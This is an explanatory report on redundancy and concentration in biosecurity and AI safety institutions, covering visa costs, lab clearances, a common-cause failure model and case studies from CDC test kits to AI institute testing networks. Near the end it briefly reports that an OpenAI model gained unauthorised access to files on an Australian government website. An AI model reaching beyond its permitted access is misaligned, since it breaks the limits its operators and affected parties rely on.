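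A leading AI company can afford a $100,000 visa charge for someone who may cost it $1 million a year, but for a small nonprofit the charge could equal a junior researcher's salary. The charge didn't apply to most foreign students who were already in the United States and changing to a work visa. It therefore favours large employers and people who have studied at American universities, which helps the established hubs and makes it harder to bring in someone from Nairobi or São Paulo.

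Britain's Global Talent visa is for leading or promising researchers and doesn't tie them to one employer. In 2025 it cost £766 plus a health charge of £1,035 a year, so a five-year stay came to £5,941, or about $8,000. That is less than a tenth of the American charge, but the American employer has to pay that charge, while applicants for the British visa usually pay for it themselves or ask a new employer to help. The difference gives London some advantage in recruiting from abroad, but how much is hard to say because salaries in San Francisco are often far higher.

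American visas also make it riskier to work outside a hub. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Having several possible employers nearby therefore matters more to foreign researchers than to Americans.

Visa delays affect whole organisations as well. In May 2016, 80,000 Hours announced a move to the Bay Area that it planned to finish by October. According to the Alignment Forum, it did not have visas for all its staff until April 2017.

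### Clearances, pathogens and unreleased models

A researcher with a visa may still not be allowed into a BSL-4 laboratory. Shurtleff and colleagues describe the American rules in 2012. A health screening, including a behavioural assessment, took one or two months or longer. A background investigation took another 3 to 24 months, depending on the institution and the person's history. The strictest kind led to a top-secret clearance, which the United States normally gives only to its own citizens. Some institutions required only an FBI security risk assessment, which was valid for three years and did not depend on citizenship.

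These differences affect where foreign scientists can work. A university laboratory that requires only the FBI assessment can hire from most countries, while a military laboratory may be closed to the same scientists. Those who are hired also face "deemed export" rules, under which showing a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country. An institution may therefore need a licence before colleagues can discuss that technology with them.

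Training ties the work even more closely to existing sites. New staff often needed experience in a BSL-3 laboratory before they could start at BSL-4. They then practised in pressurised suits and entered the laboratory many times with an approved mentor, until a committee allowed them to work alone. Later they could become mentors. A country that builds its first BSL-4 laboratory has no mentors, so it has to send people abroad or bring in experienced staff. Both take time and require a foreign government's consent.

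AI safety has no equivalent system for most of its work. Anyone with enough computing power can study a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But companies control who gets access to their unreleased models, which gives researchers a reason to join those companies or an organisation the companies already trust. Most of these companies and organisations are in the Bay Area and London.

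Government institutes add citizenship and residence rules. Most American federal jobs are open only to citizens, and British security vetting normally requires several years of UK residence. Neither rule suits a field that recruits internationally. A German researcher who has just moved to London could start at DeepMind as soon as her visa arrived, but might wait years to qualify for classified work on biological weapons at the AI Security Institute.

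## What happens when a hub fails: redundancy and recorded shocks

Clearances, training in pressurised suits and access to unreleased AI models take months or years to arrange. If a laboratory or testing institute stops work, nobody can build a replacement in time for an emergency, so another institution must already be able to do the job. A field can have several such institutions and still be fragile if one event could stop them all.

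### A simple model

Suppose n bodies can do the same job, and each has a probability p of failing in a given year. A fraction b of each body's failures comes from events that strike every body at once, such as a budget cut by the government that funds them all. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The remaining failures are independent of one another. The chance that all n bodies fail in the same year is then about:

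bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term, bp, is the chance of a shared event. The second, ((1 − b)p)^n, is the chance that all n bodies fail separately in the same year, since each fails on its own with probability (1 − b)p. The sum is approximate because it slightly double-counts years in which both happen. Reliability engineers use a version of this formula, the beta-factor model, for backup systems such as those in nuclear power stations.

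The table shows the results when each body has a one in ten chance of failing in a year (p = 0.1).

| Fraction of failures that strike all at once (b) | One body | Two bodies | Three bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.050 |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often biosecurity laboratories or AI safety institutes fail, and the cases below are no basis for estimating the rate, because people seldom write about the institutions that kept operating.

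If b is 0.2, adding a third body cuts the chance of total failure from 0.026 to 0.021, or from about once in 38 years to once in 49. Adding more bodies after that barely helps, because the shared events alone have a probability of 0.02. Two bodies with b at 0.05 fail together about once in 71 years, which is less often than any number of bodies with b at 0.2.

An institute in a second country can add more redundancy than a third institute in the same city. Three institutes in Washington depend on the same Congress and president, while an institute in London has a different government and budget. But a border helps only if it makes the institutes less likely to fail together. Two institutes in different countries that rely on the same donor, or on the same company for access to its models, may fail together as often as two in the same city.

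The formula also assumes that a surviving body can take over, which requires spare staff and legal permission to do the work. It further assumes that failures are unrelated to demand, but the same emergency can make a service essential and disable it.

### The faulty CDC test kits of 2020

The CDC began developing a test for the new coronavirus in January 2020, soon after the virus's genome became public, and started sending kits to state and local public health laboratories on 5 February. Within days, some laboratories found that the kits gave positive results for virus-free samples. *Comparative analysis of COVID-19 guidelines from six countries* says almost 100 laboratories reported problems. By the end of the month, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical tests, had told laboratories they could leave out the faulty ingredients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector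 general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*.

For most of the country, the failure therefore lasted about three weeks. Until other laboratories could verify their kits, the CDC's laboratory was the only one in the United States that could test patients' samples.

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, examined the failure in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The report describes a lead laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. The laboratory did research and had never been set up to manufacture tests. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part time. Outside manufacturers said they couldn't supply synthetic viral material for at least two weeks, so another CDC laboratory made it while also making the test's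 ingredients, two jobs normally kept apart because one could contaminate the other.

CDC scientists found contamination in one of the kit's three components and a design flaw in another. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* that the contamination happened while the material was in a research laboratory for quality checks. Because of the design flaw, some ingredients stuck to one another and produced a signal without any virus. In kits from the first batch, the component with the design flaw gave a false positive in 97 per cent of tests on plain water.

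The CDC had included three components partly so that the test would still work if the virus mutated. But under its instructions, a result was inconclusive if only one or two of them detected the virus. The added backup therefore made the test less reliable, because one bad component could spoil the whole test. The CDC eventually removed the flawed component.

Many other organisations in the United States could develop a test, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Defense, universities and companies. But FDA had authorised only the CDC's, so n in the model was legally close to one. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that FDA had expected the CDC test to meet the country's early needs and was slow to realise how little testing the public health laboratories were doing.

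FDA then loosened its rules during the emergency, when it is harder to check a second supplier than it is beforehand. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) describes several changes between January and May 2020 that brought more tests into use but somewhat lowered their quality.

### Who could test in February 2020

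In 2015, an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) infected 186 people in South Korea. Hospitals had no approved test and had to use products meant only for research. In response, the government created an emergency authorisation system and a standing forum with private experts.

South Korea's disease agency reported the country's first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, the same day as the first American diagnosis. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how testing then expanded. The agency gave its test method to regional public laboratories, which could soon test 2,000 people a day between them. On 29 January it published the method so that companies could develop their own products. Regulators authorised the first commercial test on 4 February, and by 7 February, 47 medical institutions had passed proficiency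 tests and started work. National capacity rose to 20,000 tests a day.

Park and colleagues work for the agency they describe, so they have some reason to present its response favourably. But dozens of South Korean institutions were testing with a commercial product in the same week that American laboratories found their only kit didn't work. South Korea's process took 10 days, compared with about 60 for the Zika virus in 2016, because officials could reuse the procedures they had written then.

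By 29 January, Europe also had 38 laboratories in 24 countries that could test for the virus. TIB Molbiol, a Berlin company, had designed a test from related coronaviruses before the new genome was public, according to *Lessons from COVID-19 on the role of the state and the market*.

But many of these laboratories used the same published method and ordered its ingredients at the same time. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* (Mögling, Meijer et al., 2020) found that six of eight supply companies had delivered contaminated ingredients. Fifteen laboratories in nine countries reported the problem. The researchers suspect that the companies were making the ingredients close to synthetic viral material, much as the CDC had done in Atlanta. Having 38 laboratories did little to prevent this common-cause failure, which crossed borders.

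The damage was smaller than in the United States, however. Six laboratories reported delays in starting their tests. Three of them distributed tests nationally, and their delays held up other laboratories by one to two weeks. The other three lost two to seven days. Some laboratories avoided any delay because they had clean material from an earlier order or could work with another laboratory, which helped more than having many laboratories with the same supplier.

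Foreign developers continued to work on tests, but they didn't fill the gap in the United States. The CDC developed its own kit instead of using the one the WHO distributed, partly because both were in development at the same time and partly because of American rules on approving tests. A foreign test can serve as a backup only if domestic regulators will accept it.

### The collapse of FTX

A funder can also be a single point of failure. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety and biosecurity among other causes, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. Sam Bankman-Fried, who backed the fund, had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange in the Bahamas that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and it never reopened.

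Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited affected organisations to apply for help, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered them faster funding. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the same fields while it worked out how selective it needed to be. Much of its money came from Facebook's parent company, which lost nearly two thirds of its stock market value in 2022. The field's largest funder therefore had less to give just when another large funder disappeared. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies both fell sharply that year, so the two funders' wealth was less independent than it looked.

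FTX's collapse could hurt even recipients that no longer needed the fund, because lawyers for FTX's creditors tried to recover past payments. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in Britain and the United States, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

The AI company Anthropic fared better, although FTX had invested $500 million in it. FTX received shares for its money, which its creditors sold for about $1.3 billion in 2024, whereas a charity that has spent a grant has nothing comparable to return.

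Being in different cities did not protect the fund's recipients from any of this. An organisation in London and another in Berkeley could lose their grants on the same day.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed on 16 April 2024 after shrinking for years. The university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. More donors would not have solved this problem, since the faculty controlled whether the institute could hire.

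The institute's slow decline gave people time to move. The Centre for the Governance of AI left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Some of the institute's biosecurity researchers found jobs elsewhere, including Cassidy Nelson, who went on to lead biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Much of the institute's work on AI governance and biosecurity had therefore moved elsewhere before it closed.

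It is harder to say who replaced its more speculative research. The institute had paid philosophers and scientists to think for years about questions with no obvious client, such as what a world with superhuman AI might be like. Policy organisations, by contrast, need to be useful to officials, and AI companies' staff have a product to work on. Some of this research continues at other universities, but nobody can know how much the institute's staff would have written.

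Having other organisations nearby probably helped with the move, as Marshall's account of shared labour markets would predict, and some researchers didn't have to leave Oxford. The simple model leaves out this advantage of hubs. A cluster may be more exposed to a local shock, but its people can recover more quickly when only one employer fails.

### Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026

American biosecurity is spread across more cities than AI safety, but the federal government owns a large part of it. In 2025 the government cut several of its agencies within a few months.

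On 27 March 2025 the health department announced it would cut 10,000 jobs, including about 2,400 at the CDC and 1,200 at the NIH. The CDC cuts included scientists at its viral hepatitis laboratory, whose genetic tests help states trace outbreaks. In June the department withdrew more than 460 of the CDC layoffs, many in the centre that ran the laboratory. For about two months, states that relied on these specialists had little chance of replacing them. The reversal suggests that the department had not fully considered what it was cutting.

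The losses at the NIH lasted longer. Kozlov (2026), in *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, reports that almost 20 per cent of the NIH's 2024 workforce of 21,000 had left or lost their jobs by February 2026. A letter from Senator Van Hollen's office (2026) says that the NIH had terminated nearly 3,500 grants. Many of these people and grants had nothing to do with biosecurity, but the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which pays for much of the country's research on dangerous pathogens, had lost more grant money than any other NIH institute.

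NIAID may reduce this work further. Van Beusekom (2026), in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*, cites staff who expect biodefence and pandemic preparedness to become lower priorities. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget, or about $2.2 billion, goes to research on emerging diseases and on biological, chemical and radiation threats. Philanthropists could rescue a few laboratories but could not replace even a quarter of that sum.

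The White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which might have coordinated a response to these losses, was idle from June 2025. Several agencies then sent staff home during the 43-day government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November. The distance between the CDC in Atlanta and the NIH in Maryland did not protect either from decisions made in Washington.

State governments took over some tasks. In September 2025, California, Oregon and Washington formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice, and a group of northeastern states did something similar. States can fairly quickly hire experts to review published evidence, but reproducing a national disease laboratory would be much harder. They also depend on federal money for much of their own public health work.

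Even where Congress maintains a budget, an agency may no longer be able to use it well. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, summarises a September 2026 review by the nonprofit Trust for America's Health. The Trust found that staff shortages, lost expertise and administrative disruption had weakened public health agencies, and warned that funding alone would not keep their programmes working. Replacing an experienced outbreak investigator can take years, even after funding is restored.

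### USAID and the World Health Organization

The United States also withdrew much of its support for outbreak work abroad. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid, and contractors for the aid agency USAID soon received orders to stop work. On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the agency's programmes. USAID stopped running foreign aid on 1 July, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes.

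An outbreak soon tested whether others could step in. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the order, Uganda's government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a relative of Ebola. Four days later, Ugandan researchers and the WHO started a vaccine trial with support from Canada, the European Union and CEPI, the vaccine partnership in Oslo. The outbreak ended in April after 14 confirmed and probable cases.

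This is encouraging, but Uganda had unusually experienced staff, and the partners had prepared for such a trial after an earlier outbreak in 2022. A response to 14 cases is also weak evidence of how much capacity remained for a larger outbreak.

A much larger Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026. By September, it had caused more than 7,000 confirmed cases and nearly 3,500 deaths, according to Pandora Report. The timing alone can't show that the American cuts made the outbreak worse. Ebola outbreaks vary widely in size, and the country had a very large one between 2018 and 2020, when American agencies were still heavily involved. A proper test would compare how quickly teams found cases and traced contacts before and after the cuts.

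President Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. But within a week of the order, CDC staff were told to stop working with the WHO. The United States had been the organisation's largest donor. Member states cut the WHO's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion.

Other governments filled part of the gap by agreeing to raise their membership fees by 20 per cent, and China pledged $500 million over five years. The WHO could continue because it had many members, but it still had to cut staff and programmes. The model doesn't capture this outcome, because it treats a body as either working or failed and leaves out bodies that survive a shock in a smaller form.

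The withdrawal from the WHO also weakened a backup for the United States itself, which needs more information from abroad because the CDC has lost staff. The same government cut the CDC and left the WHO in separate decisions, and each made the effects of the other worse.

### The halt at Fort Detrick

The NIH's Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick is one of the few laboratories in the world that can take medical scans of infected animals under BSL-4 conditions. Schemmel (2025), in *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*, reports that the health department paused research there on 29 April 2025. The facility had 168 staff before the halt.

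The department had lifted the halt by March 2026, but hadn't made clear when. In their letter that month, Senator Van Hollen and two colleagues asked for the date and for a list of the studies the halt had interrupted. They also asked what had happened to the facility's staff and animals, and why the NIH had moved the laboratory to a different division.

The facility was still resuming work in June 2026, more than 13 months after the halt. A safety committee approved new BSL-4 studies of viruses including Ebola and Marburg, subject to a further review, according to minutes published by NIH (2026). Some animal work at lower biosafety levels was not yet possible there. Several of the proposals came from Heinz Feldmann, who for many years led virology at another NIH site, Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana. NIH may therefore have used experienced people from one BSL-4 laboratory to help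 restart another.

Fort Detrick had already had a similar disruption in July 2019, when the CDC ordered the army's laboratory there to stop its work on the most dangerous pathogens because of safety concerns. The restrictions had ended by late March 2020, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020), and the laboratory took a leading part in coronavirus research. A few more months of restrictions would have kept a major biodefence laboratory out of that work during the first wave of the pandemic.

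The two laboratories are on the same base, but their halts did not overlap. Each halt concerned safety at one institution, so the other could keep working. Sharing a site matters in events such as fires or power cuts, but separate management can matter more when the problem is how people run a laboratory.

The NIH owns laboratories in Maryland and Montana, which are far apart. *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny* (Dowd, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged two scientists affiliated with the Montana site in 2026 over biological samples that they had allegedly brought into the country and misdescribed to investigators. Neither had been convicted. Dowd doesn't report a halt there, but the case drew new congressional attention to the laboratory's safety record. If the NIH or the health department decided to pause all such work, both sites could stop. University laboratories in Boston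 and Galveston would be somewhat less exposed, but not fully independent, because they also rely on federal grants.

Other laboratories can take over only some of the Fort Detrick facility's work. An ordinary BSL-4 laboratory can grow Ebola virus, but it may have no scanner inside its sealed area and no room for infected monkeys. Only 15 BSL-4 laboratories in the laboratory inventories could work with infected animals. An experiment also can't move to another laboratory halfway through, because nobody can transport an infected animal to another state.

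### A new mandate for the American AI institute

The US AI Safety Institute stayed open, but its purpose changed. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its parent agency had already removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with outside research partners.

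Technical testing continued under the new name. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a web browser for its user. That month the centre also published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The change may have made little difference to people worried about hackers or biological weapons. It mattered more to people who wanted a government body to study harms such as discrimination, or to work with other countries on common rules.

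The British institute provided some continuity. It had tested American models alongside its American counterpart in 2024, and it kept testing them after the change of mandate. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on the institute's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the American centre had closed in 2025, the British government would still have had staff who knew how to run such tests and a working relationship with the companies.

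The British institute gets its budget and mandate from London, so it is a better backup than a second institute in Washington would be. But the British institute and the existing one in Washington both depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company that stopped cooperating could shut out both. The value of b for the two institutes therefore depends on a few companies in San Francisco as well as on their governments.

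A foreign institute also can't fully replace a domestic one. British testers can tell American officials what they found, but they have no authority over an American product and may not have access to American intelligence. If the officials didn't trust the results, they would have to repeat the tests or do without them.

### When a backup adds danger

Each extra laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen is another place where an accident can happen. If each laboratory has a chance *a* of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one among *n* laboratories is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. This is close to *na* when *a* is small, so doubling the number of laboratories roughly doubles the risk.

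In the earlier example, with b at 0.2, adding a third laboratory lowers the chance that all of them stop by about 0.006. If each laboratory has a 0.002 chance of a serious accident per year, another illustrative figure, the third laboratory also raises the chance of an accident by about 0.002. The third laboratory is then worth adding only if a total stoppage would do more than a third as much harm as an accident.

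Having more laboratories that diagnose tuberculosis is likely to be worth the risk, because a stoppage could leave patients without treatment, while an accident would probably infect a few workers at most. By the same reasoning, very few laboratories should work with a virus that could start a pandemic, since an accident might kill millions of people and a stoppage might only delay research.

Governments have applied this reasoning most strictly to smallpox. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of the disease, caught it in 1978 at the medical school in Birmingham, England, where she worked and where a laboratory held the virus. Williams and colleagues note that how she became infected remains uncertain. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after which any new case would almost certainly have come from a laboratory. By 1984 laboratories had destroyed their stocks or transferred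 them to one of two authorised sites, which are now the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR in Siberia.

Having two sites in rival countries keeps both the number of laboratories and the value of b low. Neither Washington nor Moscow can close both VECTOR and the CDC's laboratory. The arrangement owes at least as much to politics as to planning, because neither government has wanted to give up its stock while the other kept one. The WHO's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy both stocks.

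Keeping smallpox virus at only two sites still carries some risk. In September 2019 a gas explosion during repairs at VECTOR injured a worker, though Russian officials said no dangerous material was in that part of the building. Limiting the number of sites works only if all the virus is accounted for. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, and tests showed that two still contained live virus.

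Accident records are too poor to give a reliable value for *a*. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.73 recorded exposures a year worldwide, accidental or deliberate, but believe the records greatly undercount them. Most exposures infect few people or none, but a few are much worse. In 1979, a leak from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk spread anthrax and killed at least 68 people. The last nine known SARS cases, in 2004, also came from an outbreak that began with research on the virus.

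Countries can often become more resilient without holding more stocks of dangerous pathogens. In the model, if placing two laboratories under different governments lowers b from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of losing both falls from 0.026 to 0.014. The number of laboratories stays the same, so the accident risk need not rise if both places have equally good safety standards. Governments can also agree in advance to take over one another's urgent work.

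Many useful backups don't require handling a dangerous virus. Seegene, a South Korean company with 125 employees, developed its coronavirus test from the published genome, without a sample of the virus. A second supplier of test ingredients, or a regulator ready to approve a foreign test, would have helped the United States in February 2020 without creating another place where a virus could leak.

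Extra policy analysts and AI evaluators carry no such accident risk. A second team that checks a pandemic plan handles no pathogens. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model needs good computer security, because an intruder might steal the model or the dangerous information it produced in testing. But evaluators can often run their tests through the company's servers without holding a copy of the model. The main drawbacks of adding a team are that it needs funding and hires skilled people who might otherwise have worked for an existing one.

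## Who takes part in international coordination

One country's laboratory or testing team can do the work of another's only if their governments have already arranged to share results, virus samples or access to AI models. Nearly every country belongs to the main biosecurity treaty, but its support office has a staff of four. AI safety has no comparable treaty, and most joint technical work happens within a ten-member network of government institutes. These institutes depend on American and Chinese companies for access to most of the advanced models.

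### Countries outside the AI agreements

In September 2024 an expert group advising the UN Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which counts the countries that took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 of the UN's 193 members (61 per cent), most of them in the Global South, took part in none.

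Only those seven countries could have taken part in every initiative, because one was a statement by the G7, and they are its members. The figure of 118 also depends on leaving out UN bodies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) notes that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has 194 member states and adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. If the count had included UNESCO, almost no country would have been left out.

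Some of the 118 countries that had taken part in none of the seven earlier initiatives have since joined newer ones. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations signed the declaration of a summit in New Delhi (Davison, 2026, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). Only 75 countries had taken part in any of the earlier initiatives, so at least 13 of the 88 signatories were newcomers or international organisations. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Ethiopia was one of them, according to the Chinese state media report *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (Xinhua, 2026).

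Binding commitments have spread much less. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international agreement on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Okolo and Raji report that 16 countries had signed it by July 2025, none of them from what Okolo and Raji call the Global Majority, which largely overlaps with the Global South. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it.

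### Summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits attracted more signatories as they moved away from their original subject.

| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration or ministerial statement |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or the United Kingdom |
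| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations |

The Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and in Seoul ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. China signed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul agreement. The New Delhi text was mainly about wider access to AI resources and trustworthy, human-centred development. The United States signed it, although the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

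This pattern fits the claim that larger groups can agree only on vaguer texts. But each host also chose its own theme, and India wanted to discuss farming, health and education. With only four summits, the effect of a longer guest list is hard to separate from that of a different host.

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, criticises the early summits for their limited range of countries and for a lack of openness about how organisers chose participants. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration.

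### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

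The membership hadn't changed by July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither China nor India is a member, although India has an institute. Germany takes part only through the EU, but it formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

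Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, and the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, names the models that members used in both.

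| Joint test | Leaders | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Early 2025, on safety in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 |
| July 2025, on AI agents | Singapore, United Kingdom | Not named |

The United States helped lead the first test but isn't among the participants listed for the other two. But it has stayed in the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of testing practices the members agree on.

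Members divided the work in the July 2025 test of AI agents, which are systems that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cyberattacks. For fraud and leaks, members adapted tasks from public datasets and translated them from English into eight languages. Singapore then ran the main tests on its own software, France and South Korea ran variations, and people from the participating institutes checked the results in their own languages.

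Most of the 158 English tasks came from existing datasets. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for the agents to use. The languages included Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, although the countries where most of their speakers live are not in the network. Members can therefore test a language without involving the governments of most of its speakers.

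Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors but not their affiliations. The order of the names suggests that they are grouped by member, with about 14 people from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from Britain and four from Kenya. If so, participation measured by authorship was fairly even across the nine members that took part, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.14, equivalent to about seven members of equal size.

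Control over the tests was less evenly shared. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what all ten members did in the three exercises. It distinguishes the authority to design an evaluation from control of the computing, data, funding and model access needed to run it. It also distinguishes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from supplying tasks or translations under rules others set.

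In each exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model. In the cyberattack tests, by contrast, the EU AI Office ran evaluations that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the office was one of three members to run them.

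These findings come from published documents, which may leave out informal work. They also don't show that Kenya couldn't have run the tests if asked. Still, Kenya and Britain appear as equals on a membership list but not in the record of who ran the models.

Some of the work has moved to smaller groups. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents would reveal sensitive data during 12 routine office tasks, such as employee onboarding. Two institutes can divide such work more easily than ten, but other members have to wait for the published methods. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests joint funding to pay for a secretariat and help poorer members take part.

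### Testing by permission

In Akimitsu's data for 2025, American and Chinese developers released 147 of 164 frontier models, or 90 per cent. A government that wants to test such a model before release usually needs the developer's permission. The first two joint tests used models with published weights, so they needed no special access, but they couldn't show whether the network could examine an unreleased model together.

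Britain has had the best access of any government outside the two countries, but it lost some of that access in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

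The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had given only to American organisations. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

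The interruption was short for at least some models. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the announcement didn't name every model. Narayan also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

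After this episode, the British institute looks like a weaker backup for the American one, because a decision in Washington can interrupt its access even when a company is willing to cooperate. In the failure model's terms, the two institutes have a higher *b* than expected from their separate budgets.

The EU's AI Act offers a partial alternative to agreements with the companies by allowing the AI Office to demand access to general-purpose models sold in Europe. That power would be of little use if a developer kept a model like Mythos 5.1 off the European market. Countries with neither such a law nor such agreements have to rely on other governments' findings or wait until a model is public.

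### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

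The argument for talks between these two countries is that rules both enforced on their own companies would have covered 90 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's data. The network of institutes would have covered at most 52 per cent, even if every developer in its member countries had cooperated, because it doesn't include China. These shares count every model equally, but a single very capable model could matter more than dozens of others.

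There is some precedent for quick agreement between the United States and China. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that commitment is one sentence long, and neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping it. Official talks on AI risk in Geneva six months earlier had ended without a joint statement.

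American and Chinese systems can harm other countries that are not part of this dialogue. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no right to be told about such an incident or to help investigate it. Australia has other ways to raise the matter with Washington, but many countries have fewer.

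### Who writes the scientific assessments

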